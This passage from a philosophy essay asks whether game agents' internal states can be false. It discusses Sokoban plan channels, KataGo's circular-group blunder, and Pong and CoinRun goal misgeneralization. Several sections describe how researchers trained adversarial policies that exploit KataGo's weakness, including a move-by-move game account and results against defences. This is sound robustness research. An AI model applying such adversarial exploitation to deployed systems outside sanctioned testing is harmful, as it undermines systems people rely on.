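| Direction of the agent's next step | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

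The average effect is the share of edits that the agent followed. The best-case effect counts a success if the agent followed an edit towards at least one of the three other directions without obviously jamming a box. For boxes, the large gap between the two effects suggests that the agent resists pushes that would ruin the level. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it instead.

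The low figures for the agent's own steps seem to conflict with the success rates of over 90% in the handmade levels. One likely reason is that a state for walking matters only while the agent isn't pushing a box, but the tests on standard levels also included moments when it was pushing one.

### How the network extends a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan can be read without a probe. The network has 96 *channels*, each with one activation per square, and 59 of them mark future moves. For example, a high activation in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these *path channels* had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

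Editing these channels also worked better than editing along a probe's direction. It redirected boxes in 86.3% of cases and the agent's own steps in 53.2%, while probe edits succeeded in at most 82.5% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also weighted channels that only correlate with the plan.

The network builds routes with *plan extension kernels*, small sets of weights that copy an activation from one square to the next. Some extend a route forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Suppose a box stands at the left end of a corridor and the target lies just beyond the right end. An idealised "right" channel would develop like this:

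| | Square 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (beside target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one extension | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two extensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other kernels let a route turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels pass these back along the route until it disappears and an alternative can take over. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

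The researchers also extended the agent's abilities by multiplying the strength of the kernels by 1.4. The agent had trained only on grids of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, but with this change it solved a 40 by 40 level. This is good evidence that the kernels work as described.

### Does the agent search?

Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent searches. In their view, it extends several routes at once from both ends, evaluates them and changes those that don't work. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively disagreed. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found a plan that guides the agent, but no state that gives the value of each plan. The benefit of extra thinking also didn't depend on how much work a level required from A*, a standard search program.

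Their 2025 study narrows the dispute. It accepts that the network plans from both ends and shows two routes active at the same time, with one suppressing the other. It also likens the strength of an activation to a value, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. It is unclear whether this counts as evaluating outcomes. The agent is penalized for every step, but the activations don't become weaker on longer routes. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. So the agent's preference for short routes doesn't show that it has a state with the content "this route is shorter", which could be true or false.

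The evidence for search also seems harder to find than the evidence for a plan. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and the original study's question, but not its results. The teams recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average. They did best on probing and worse on interventions, and they didn't find that the agent plans both forward and backward.

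### Inventories and shopping lists

Philosophers distinguish predictions from intentions by their *direction of fit*. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) explains the idea with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can be an inventory of what someone has bought or a shopping list of what to buy. If the list includes eggs but the bag has none, an inventory is wrong, whereas a shopping list is fine and the shopper has missed something.

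Beliefs, including predictions, are like the inventory because they should match the world, while desires are like the shopping list because the world should come to match them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* expresses this difference by giving beliefs *truth conditions* and desires *satisfaction conditions*. Intentions also have satisfaction conditions, though philosophers disagree about whether they involve beliefs.

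Suppose a probe decodes "right" at a box's square. The decoded state could be a prediction, which is true if the agent next pushes the box to the right, or an intention, which is fulfilled under the same condition. The labels only record where the box went, so we can't use the probe's accuracy to determine which it is.

### A plan that makes itself come true

The edits seem to suggest that the plan is an intention. If the state merely predicted the agent's route, editing it towards the long route would make the prediction false, and the agent would still take the short one. But some predictions bring about what they predict, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains David Velleman's argument that intentions are expectations of this kind. In his view, we expect to do something and do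 it partly because we want the expectation to come true.

Michael Bratman objects that this would make us equally eager to fulfil expectations that aren't intentions, such as the belief that we are about to trip over a step. The objection suggests an experiment. If researchers could find a state in the Sokoban network that predicts a mistake, they could strengthen it and see whether the mistake becomes more likely. If it didn't, the network would have predictions of its own behaviour that differ from its plan.

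The way a plan begins also fits an intention better than a prediction. At the start of a level, the network activates squares around each target before it has found a route to any of them. Most of these activations would be premature as predictions, since a box will usually arrive from only one side, but they make more sense as possible last steps of a plan. Paul Grice raised a similar objection to the idea that an intention is a belief. He thought decisions would be a kind of "licensed wishful thinking" if just deciding to do something could make us believe, without evidence, that we will do it.

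The plan changes when an obstacle blocks it, but this is less informative because both a prediction and an intention should change in that case. A wall is evidence that the box won't go that way, and also a reason to find another way. Bratman adds that intentions resist reconsideration, which is part of what makes them useful for planning ahead. The agent's commitment is weak by that standard, because it soon dropped the plans that researchers had imposed on it. But a good human planner might do the same on noticing a better route, especially if reconsidering took almost no effort.

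Ordinary Sokoban can't show whether the plan is a prediction or an intention, because legal pushes always work and boxes move only when the agent pushes them. Researchers could instead train an agent on levels with conveyor belts that carry boxes upwards without a push. If the path channels marked "up" on the belts, where the agent has nothing to do, they would be describing the box's path. They would look more like instructions if they marked only the pushes.

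### What success semantics would make of the plan

The answer matters for success semantics because Whyte's formula gives truth conditions only to beliefs. If the plan is purely an intention, then, like a shopping list, it is neither true nor false. Whyte's method would treat it more like a non-basic desire, whose content depends on the truth conditions of beliefs. Any false beliefs would have to be elsewhere in the network, perhaps in the eight channels that mostly mark where targets, boxes and the agent are.

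If the plan is a belief, success semantics gives it a different content from the researchers' label. Suppose the agent's goal is to solve the level, and a state causes it to push a box to the right. The push leads to success if it is part of a solution, so the state's content is that the push is part of a solution, not just that the box will go right. The table compares the readings.

| What the agent does | Prediction: "the box will go right" | Intention to push it right | Belief: "pushing it right is part of a solution" |
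|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes it right and solves the level | true | fulfilled | true |
| Pushes it right and jams it | true | fulfilled | false |
| Pushes it up, though right would also have worked | false | unfulfilled | true |
| Pushes it up, and right would have jammed it | false | unfulfilled | false |

The case in the second row occurs in real games. Taufeeque and colleagues studied levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking time. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on average, which could make the level impossible. A probe for future pushes could predict every push in such a level correctly even though the plan led the agent to fail. Researchers looking for false states should therefore examine the plans that ruin a level, including those that the probe predicts correctly.

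They would still have to find out which part of the plan caused the failure. A push to the right may be part of a good solution even when the attempt fails because of a later mistake with another box. They could identify the faulty part by comparing many levels where the same state occurs with different plans for the other boxes.

Some philosophers would reject the choice between belief and intention. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that an intention to do something is a belief, based on practical reasoning, that one will do it. On their view, the plan could be both an intention and something true or false, with its truth condition given in the table's first column of readings. But success semantics would not supply that condition, because when the agent jams a box by pushing it to the right, the belief "the box will go right" is true and the action still fails.

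### States that do both jobs

Millikan proposes that some simple states describe the world and direct action at the same time. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks, and they come and eat. The call directs the chicks to come and also describes the place as having food, because it does its job only if there is food there. The call leads straight to action, so the chicks don't need to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat.

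In the agent's plan, an activation in a "right" channel could both direct the agent to push the box right and describe that push as part of a route to a target. The description would be false when the push jams the box. This reading fits the way walls and targets shape the activations, much as the food determines where the hen calls. It also suits Ramsey's original proposal better than it suits Whyte's formula, because Ramsey's account of the chicken includes no separate desire.

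Millikan thinks human intentions both direct and describe, but in another way. Someone who has decided to be in Paris on Friday can use the same state to guide their travel and to work out that they can't attend a meeting at home that day. The two contents coincide, because the state directs the person to be in Paris and also describes them as being there.

There are hints that the Sokoban network also uses its plan as a description. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions at different times, separate long-term channels hold the second push until the first is over. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the network estimates its future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels, which would mean it uses the plan as information about how far there is to go. Neither hint is conclusive, because the long-term channels might only store instructions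 in order, and in this kind of training the reward estimate helps the agent learn but doesn't choose its moves. One test would be to change the plan for one box and check whether the network adjusts its plan for another box to the new route.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that the category may be too wide. He argues that if we combine it with teleosemantics, which derives a representation's content from its function, every representation is pushmi-pullyu. The label would then not distinguish simple states from other representations.

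In the Sokoban network, at least, we can distinguish between kinds of channels without relying on that theory. The channels that mark targets feed into routes from many directions, so they come closer to pure description. Other channels hold only the agent's next step, and editing one group of them changed the agent's move in 99.7% of cases. It seems that such a state could be wrong only about whether the step is a good one. The path channels lie between these two kinds. They respond to the layout of the board and also determine where the boxes go, so they are the network's best candidates for states that both describe and direct.

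## Is KataGo's blunder with circular groups a false representation?

When the Sokoban agent ruins a level, it is hard to say which of its states, if any, was false. The Go program KataGo provides a clearer candidate for a false state. David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It learned mainly by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human. But if an opponent gets it to build a large ring of stones, it often treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

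### Liberties, capture and life

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. At the end, the player who holds more of the board wins.

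A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it, and *dead* if its owner can't save it. Most living groups have two eyes, which are separate empty points inside the group. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both at once, which the rules don't allow. If two groups without two eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins. A player who misjudges the liberties of a large group can therefore lose the game.

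Most groups branch like a tree, but a *cyclic group* closes into a ring around enemy stones. Tiny rings around a single eye are common, but in a 2023 online discussion, Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games.

### How the attack unfolds

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, an opponent whose only goal was to beat KataGo. It learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict that copy's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to exploit KataGo's blunder with circular groups. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

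They describe one game in detail, with KataGo playing Black:

1. The adversary opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group that looks dead by normal standards.
3. From move 74, it slowly surrounds the black stones near this group. Over the next hundred moves or so, these stones link up into a ring, with white stones both inside and outside.
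4. Until White's move 189, Black could save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring.

In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
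|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary ranked as a novice on a public Go server after more than 2,300 games, so it must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

More search helps KataGo because a search that reaches the capture can correct the network's evaluation. But adversaries trained against more search learned to set up captures that take more moves to complete. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it didn't find a winning move even with a billion visits.

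Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on the same server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. A person can therefore learn to exploit the weakness with a general strategy, without memorising a sequence of moves.

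### Recolouring one stone

A lost game doesn't show exactly what KataGo misjudged, because many things on the board might have caused the error. Wang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of nearly identical positions.

| Source of the pair | Difference between the two boards | Effect on the ring | Is the ring alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real game against a human | One stone has the other colour | Breaks it | No |
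| Constructed by hand | Two neighbouring stones swap colours | Breaks it | No |
| Adapted from an adversary's game | One stone is one point away | Leaves it open | Yes |
| Control | The latest stone is elsewhere | None, as it was already broken | – |

In the pair from the real game, recolouring the stone changes the score by at most one point and doesn't affect who is winning. Every group has the same number of liberties as before, the same groups are alive or dead, and the best moves are the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently when they use the network without search.

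Something about the closed ring seems to cause KataGo's error. If KataGo misjudged the ring because the fight was complicated, it should have the same trouble on the board where the ring is broken. If it simply failed to detect how few liberties the group had, breaking the ring shouldn't help, because the number of liberties doesn't change.

Wu reports the same result for many positions. This matters because recolouring a stone also changes the local pattern around it, so one pair could be a coincidence. The misjudgement disappears when someone breaks the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. It occurs whether most of the ring's liberties are inside or outside.

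### Two channels in layer 26

Wang and colleagues then compared the network's activations on the paired boards. In layer 26, breaking the ring changed the activations of a few of the 256 channels, two in particular, across the whole board and not just near the recoloured stone. Earlier layers showed no comparable change.

The same two channels stood out in the hand-made pair and, more faintly, in the pair with a living ring, but not in the control. They also differed between KataGo and a later version trained on rings. On a complete ring, the extra training changed these channels much as breaking the ring did.

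This is a good lead, but it doesn't explain the error, because the channels may only pass on a mistake from an earlier layer. When the researchers compared versions of KataGo from before and after the training on rings, differences began to appear after about layer 11 and became pronounced from around layer 16, especially at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem.

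A change across the whole board could also mean that the channels carry a summary, such as which player is ahead. KataGo's network can combine information from the whole board in a single layer, so once it has evaluated the ring wrongly, the error could spread across the board. The channels would then change because the evaluation changes, and we couldn't infer from them how the network reached that evaluation.

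The living ring is another reason for caution. That group is safe whether or not the ring closes, so a channel that only marked safe groups should be the same on both boards. The faint difference suggests that the channels also respond to something else, such as the closed shape, an inflated liberty count or the network's confidence that the group is safe.

An intervention could show whether these channels contribute to the error. Researchers could copy the channels' activations from the board with the broken ring into the network's run on the board with the complete ring. If KataGo then detected the danger and defended in time, the channels would carry at least part of the error. This experiment would also be a version of Harding's correction test, applied to a mistake that the network makes by itself.

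### Counting around a ring

Wu's explanation is that a convolutional network, which passes information mostly between neighbouring points, could count a group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. A stone might receive a count of three from the east, add one liberty of its own and pass four to the west. In a group that branches like a tree, each liberty reaches each stone by only one route, so the total is correct.

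In a ring, counts arrive from both directions and can keep going round. Suppose a group has 20 stones and four liberties, next to stones 1, 6, 11 and 16. The table shows the total at stone 1 when the stones form a line and when the ends join to form a ring.

| Steps | Total in a line | Total in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 15 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 | 4 | 13 |

After ten steps, the network has already counted the liberty on the far side of the ring twice, once from each direction. After 30 steps, it counts 13 liberties for a group that has four, so KataGo would treat the group as safe. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu argues that training did little to favor this more complicated method, because large rings are so rare. He was over 70% confident in the general idea.

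Wu's explanation accounts for why breaking the ring helps and why KataGo is too optimistic about rings, but nobody has found a faulty liberty count in the network. Wang and colleagues also note that KataGo receives liberty counts as input, so Wu's explanation works only if the network relies on a faulty count of its own even though a correct one is available. This might happen if the input is less useful for large groups, but that needs testing.

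In Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu is less definite, saying that people aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He adds that rings can also break the rule that an eye usually doesn't count if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a shape called the *two-headed dragon*, a ring has two eyes that fail this test but keep it alive anyway. A network relying on the rule would underrate such a ring, so the example shows that closing a loop can break more than one useful rule, but it can't explain why KataGo overrates doomed rings.

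### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. Wu chose these positions by hand and included similar groups with different numbers of liberties. Within six months, the original adversary no longer beat new versions that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against one of these versions at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but built it at the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

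In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, a transformer designed for images. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary beat each network.

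| Defended network | Visits | Won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates also depend on how long each adversary trained, so they don't rank the defences exactly. But all these adversaries won by capturing rings. The May 2024 version had trained on positions from the attack that beat its predecessor, and still lost to an adversary that built larger, oblong rings.

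The network that went through nine rounds could beat every adversary from earlier rounds. The new rings differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to humans and don't make a ring harder to defend, but that the network's training didn't generalize smoothly from one kind of ring to another.

The vision transformer won two of three games against professionals, but at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine also beat it with a circular group. A transformer doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, so Wu's explanation can't be complete, though it might still learn a similar count.

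Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the error instead, because a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions. Results from Ju and colleagues, whose networks learned from human games, suggest that self-play isn't necessary for the error either. They started games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, and the original adversary beat their convolutional network in 70.44% of them. Their ResTNet network, which mixes convolutional and transformer blocks, lost only 23.91%. Large rings are probably rare in both KataGo's self-play and these human games.

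Ju and colleagues also gave each network an output that predicts who will own each point at the end, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. On the games with rings, the average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If every point ends up as either 1 or −1, a network that always answered 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network therefore often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence. The mixed network's error was much lower, but no lower than that of always answering 0, perhaps because it read some rings correctly and others very badly. A new adversary trained against the mixed network might win more often than the original one did.

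In the 2026 interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the examples added by hand. He still calls the underlying problem "unsolved". Rings differ in size, liberties, eyes and the groups they are fighting, in too many combinations to cover with examples. KataGo has since released transformer networks of its own, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they make its analysis significantly stronger. Greater strength doesn't guarantee that they judge rings correctly, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the attack first worked.

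### Three readings of the error

Suppose that a state in KataGo's network leads it to leave a group undefended, and that this state is active for a circular group that will be captured. We can understand the mistake in at least three ways.

- **A false state.** The state means "this group is safe". The ring isn't safe, so the state is false. KataGo reaches it by a method that works for ordinary groups and fails for rings.
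- **A true state with a narrower content.** The state means something like "adding up liberties along the stones gives a high number". This is true of the ring, because the count goes round more than once. The mistake comes later, when the network treats the high number as a sign of safety.
- **No content.** The network has learned a statistical rule that fits the positions in its training. A ring lies outside the range of that rule, and the output there is a bad extrapolation that doesn't represent the ring as safe or as anything else.

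The narrower content resembles an idea from the online discussion Wu took part in. One comment there distinguishes the real concept of liberties from a simpler one that doesn't track what has already been counted. The two agree in nearly every normal game, so training could hardly steer the network toward one over the other. If it learned the simpler one, its state could be accurate but misused, like the vision of someone wearing goggles that shift the view.

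The readings lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Test | False state | Narrower content | No content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes fitted on ordinary groups | A probe for safety answers "safe" on doomed rings | A probe for the looped count works equally well on rings | Probes that agree on ordinary groups disagree on rings |
| Repair | Training corrects how the network reaches "safe" | The old state remains, and the network learns to treat rings differently | Each repair works only for rings like those in the examples |
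| Transfer | Networks that judge safety by the same method share the error | Networks that learned the same narrow property share the error | Networks of different designs make different errors |

These are tendencies, because each reading is compatible with some unexpected results. The studies also tested repair and transfer much more thoroughly than the first row.

The ownership output of Ju and colleagues comes closest to a probe for safety. It was trained to predict who would own each point, and it assigned many rings to the wrong player with high confidence. Those predictions are wrong on any of the three readings, but the state behind them need not be false, since an accurate looped count could also lead to a wrong prediction. To look for the looped count, researchers could build rings of different lengths with the same liberties and real safety. If a state rose with the number of times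 a count could have gone round the ring, it would be tracking that count. This would establish the cause of the error, but the state might still mean "safe", because a faulty count can cause a false belief.

The results on repair are the best support for the no-content reading. After KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training, it lost to others that differ in ways people find unimportant. If it had a general concept of safety and a single faulty method of counting, one might expect correcting the method to fix all rings at once. But the training may have taught it exceptions for particular rings without correcting the method. Someone with a wrong rule for train times could similarly memorise the right times for a few trains and still have false beliefs about the others.

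The layer 26 results fit a false state slightly better. Training on rings changed the two channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did, as though the network had stopped treating that ring as safe. If training had only changed how the network used the old state, we would expect the change to appear elsewhere. This evidence is weak because nobody knows whether these channels contain the relevant state.

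Other programs also misjudge rings, which counts against the idea that each network extrapolates in its own way. Wu tested three other programs by hand, and all of them badly misjudged rings. People have also used rings to beat several other leading programs, and the vision transformer has the same weakness despite its different design. However, the original adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against them. These low rates may not reflect how well the programs judge rings, because the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. There is stronger evidence that networks differ in the adversary's results after it trained against the defended KataGo, when its win rate against the old version fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. The networks appear to share a general weakness but differ in which rings they misjudge.

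A shared weakness doesn't completely rule out the no-content reading, since networks with similar training may extrapolate in similar ways. But extrapolation can produce false beliefs. A child who has seen no sea animals except fish may call a whale a fish, and that belief is false even though the child saw nothing like a whale while learning the word. The no-content reading therefore needs a further reason why the network's state has no content when the board contains a circular group.

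Tseng and colleagues say that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, but the paired positions suggest a more precise description. The network responds to whether the ring is closed, since recolouring one stone changes its activations and its evaluation, but it doesn't respond in the way that good play requires. It may lack a state that means "this is a ring" and still have one that wrongly means "this group is safe".

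Better experiments could show whether KataGo has one state that guides its decisions about a group's safety, and whether that state contains a looped count. If both turn out to be true, we still won't know from the experiments whether the state falsely represents the group as safe or correctly represents something narrower. Success semantics would favour the false representation, because leaving the ring undefended works only if the ring is safe. A theory based on what the state tracked during training might favour the narrower content.

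## What truth conditions does success semantics give to a game agent's states?

Under success semantics, a state's truth condition is whatever must be the case for the resulting actions to succeed. Ramsey, Whyte, Blackburn and Nanay wrote about people and animals. The arguments below extend their views to agents that play Pong, Go and other games.

### A paddle that moves up

Suppose a Pong agent has a state U that makes its paddle move up. The agent's paddle is in the middle, the ball is flying straight towards the agent's side, and the goal is to return it. Suppose also that U is active whenever the opponent's paddle is high. This works well in normal play because the opponent follows the ball.

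| Ball | Opponent's paddle | Is U active? | Would moving up return the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | Yes |
| High | Low | No | Yes |
| Low | High | Yes | No |
| Low | Low | No | No |

Whyte's formula covers every action a belief *would* cause, so the rows where U is inactive count too. A researcher could activate U in those situations and see whether moving up works. Moving up works exactly when the ball is high, wherever the opponent's paddle is, so U's truth condition is that the ball is high, even though U tracks the opponent's paddle. When the opponent's paddle is high and the ball is low, U is active but false.

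Situations like this arise in practice. Most agents lost heavily when the opponent stood still while the ball flew towards them. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball did no better than random play when they faced a person or an opponent that followed it only half the time. If a state like U causes these losses, it is false in those games under success semantics.

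A state that only ever moves the paddle up could just as well mean "moving up will work". González de Prado Salas calls such beliefs *instrumental* and grants that success semantics gives them the right truth conditions. But the theory is also meant to explain ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that a glass contains water.

A state with more varied effects would be a better candidate for representing the ball's height. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, the game allows three paddle motions: up, down and staying put. Suppose a state V combines with another state for the height of the agent's own paddle. Together they move the paddle up if it is below the ball, move it down if it is above, and keep it still if it is level. V's truth condition can't be "moving up will work", because V often leads to other moves. All of these moves succeed only if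 the ball is at the same height. To check whether a decoded state is like U or like V, researchers could make the same edit to it with the agent's paddle in different places and see whether the agent's move changes accordingly.

Blackburn's version also picks out the ball, as long as we separate why a move succeeded from why the agent made it. The agent moved up in response to the opponent's paddle, but the move worked because of the ball's height.

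Nanay's formula is less decisive. Imagine 100 balls. The ball and the opponent's paddle are both high for 49 of them and both low for another 49. Only the ball is high for one, and only the paddle is high for the other. If a researcher made the agent move up every time, the chance of success would be 1 with a high ball and 0 with a low one. It would also be 49/50 = 0.98 with the opponent's paddle high and 1/50 = 0.02 with it low. Both conditions raise the probability of success, so both pass Nanay's test. We can rule out the opponent's paddle only if we hold the ball's height fixed, since moving up returns every high ball whatever the opponent is doing. Nanay requires the probability to rise regardless of what else is in the agent's mind, but he doesn't require us to hold other parts of the world fixed.

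### A group left undefended

Nobody has yet found a single state in KataGo that guides its decisions about a group's safety. Suppose there is one, S, that leads KataGo to play elsewhere instead of defending a group large enough to decide the game. KataGo's goal is to win, and playing elsewhere loses the game if the opponent can capture the group, but not otherwise. S therefore means that the group is safe, and it is false when the group is a ring that the opponent can capture.

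The rival reading was that S correctly represents a high count of liberties, which goes round the ring more than once. The two readings differ in half of these cases:

| Group | Looped count | Safe? | Does playing elsewhere work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group with plenty of liberties | High | Yes | Yes |
| Group with two eyes and no other liberties | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary group that is losing a race | Low | No | No |
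| Doomed ring | High | No | No |

Success depends on safety. The looped count may explain why S is active, but it doesn't determine whether ignoring the group will work.

"Safe" is still not quite right, because S requires only that the group can do without a defensive move this turn. In the game that Wang and colleagues describe, Black could have saved the ring at any time before White's move 189, so playing elsewhere before then didn't lose it. S could therefore stay active and unchanged for a hundred moves, be true for all of them, and then become false at the last chance to save the ring.

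Playing elsewhere is also right when a group is beyond saving, because another stone there would be wasted. So we can't tell from this action alone whether S means "the group is safe" or "the group is safe or already lost". Whyte's method is to look for other actions that S causes. If S also leads KataGo to make attacks on nearby stones that rely on the ring's strength, those attacks will work only if the ring lives. If S only stops KataGo from defending, its content is just that a defensive move isn't worth making. S is still false on that reading when KataGo has its last chance to save the ring.

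### What counts as success?

Both derivations took the agent's goal for granted, and the game CoinRun shows why that matters. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game with levels in which the agent starts at the left end and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

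Suppose a state makes the agent keep running right when the coin is behind it.

| Assumed goal | Does running right succeed? | Truth condition of the state | True or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the coin | No | The coin is to the right | False |
| Reaching the end | Yes | The end is to the right | True |

Whyte would look for a basic desire in the agent. The content of such a desire is whatever satisfies it in a way that reinforces behaviour. In training, the agent always reached the coin and the end of the level together, so the rewards it received don't settle which of the two it desired. But Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, points out that Whyte means what *would* reinforce the behaviour, even if it never actually does. If training had continued with the coin elsewhere, only reaching the coin would have brought a reward, so Whyte's test favours the coin.

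However, a finished agent usually has fixed weights, so nothing reinforces its behaviour any more. Training it further could change what it pursues. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. So the test may reveal what the agent would come to want rather than what it wants now. Hattiangadi's objection to Whyte's perceptual improvements has a counterpart here, because we would need to know the agent's goal to decide which further training leaves that goal unchanged.

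Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, offers a way to avoid this problem by basing a system's goals on its past learning. Butlin argues that a system is an agent if it learned to produce outputs because they contribute to a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. It remains an agent after its learning stops, since that learning still explains what it does. In CoinRun the feedback was the reward for reaching the coin, so this account also makes the coin the natural goal.

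One could instead infer the goal from the agent's current behavior. Di Langosco and colleagues distinguish running to the end without the coin from a *failure of capability*, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that gets past every obstacle on its way to the end seems to be trying to get there. But the evidence isn't entirely clear. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a gap that better avoidance of lava and monsters could explain. However, Di Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

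Inferring goals from behaviour would also undermine the result for Pong. We could say that the Pong agent's goal is to line its paddle up with the opponent's. U would then mean "the opponent's paddle is high", and it would be true in all the games the agent loses. A good reason to reject this goal is that lining up the paddles was never rewarded in training unless it also helped the agent return the ball. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin. Anyone who thinks the CoinRun agent wants to reach the end needs another reason to deny that the Pong agent wants to line up its paddle. One possible reason is that the CoinRun agent overcomes many different obstacles to reach the end, and nobody has shown that the Pong agent would do anything comparable to line up its paddle.

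The style of play that earns the most reward may not win the most games. A Pong agent gets a reward of 1 when its opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent misses, and the first player to score 21 wins. Suppose bold play wins half the games 21–0 and loses the other half 20–21, while careful play wins every game 21–20. Bold play earns an average reward of (21 − 1)/2 = 10 per game and careful play earns 1, but careful play wins twice as many games. A state that leads to bold shots could therefore be true if success means reward and false if it means winning.

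Nanay's version avoids some of these questions because it concerns only the immediate action. A jump over a gap succeeds if the agent lands on the other side, whether it is trying to reach the coin or the end of the level, so a state that guides the jump can represent the width of the gap in either case. This doesn't help with U, because we still have to decide whether its immediate action is returning the ball or lining up with the opponent. Blackburn's version needs a prior account of success as much as Whyte's does.

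### Luck, weak opponents and search

Whyte's reply to cases of lucky success, such as the traveller whose watch ran fast, also applies to Go. If a beginner overlooks a chance to capture KataGo's ring and KataGo wins, S is still false, because it would also lead KataGo to leave the ring undefended against an opponent who sees the capture.

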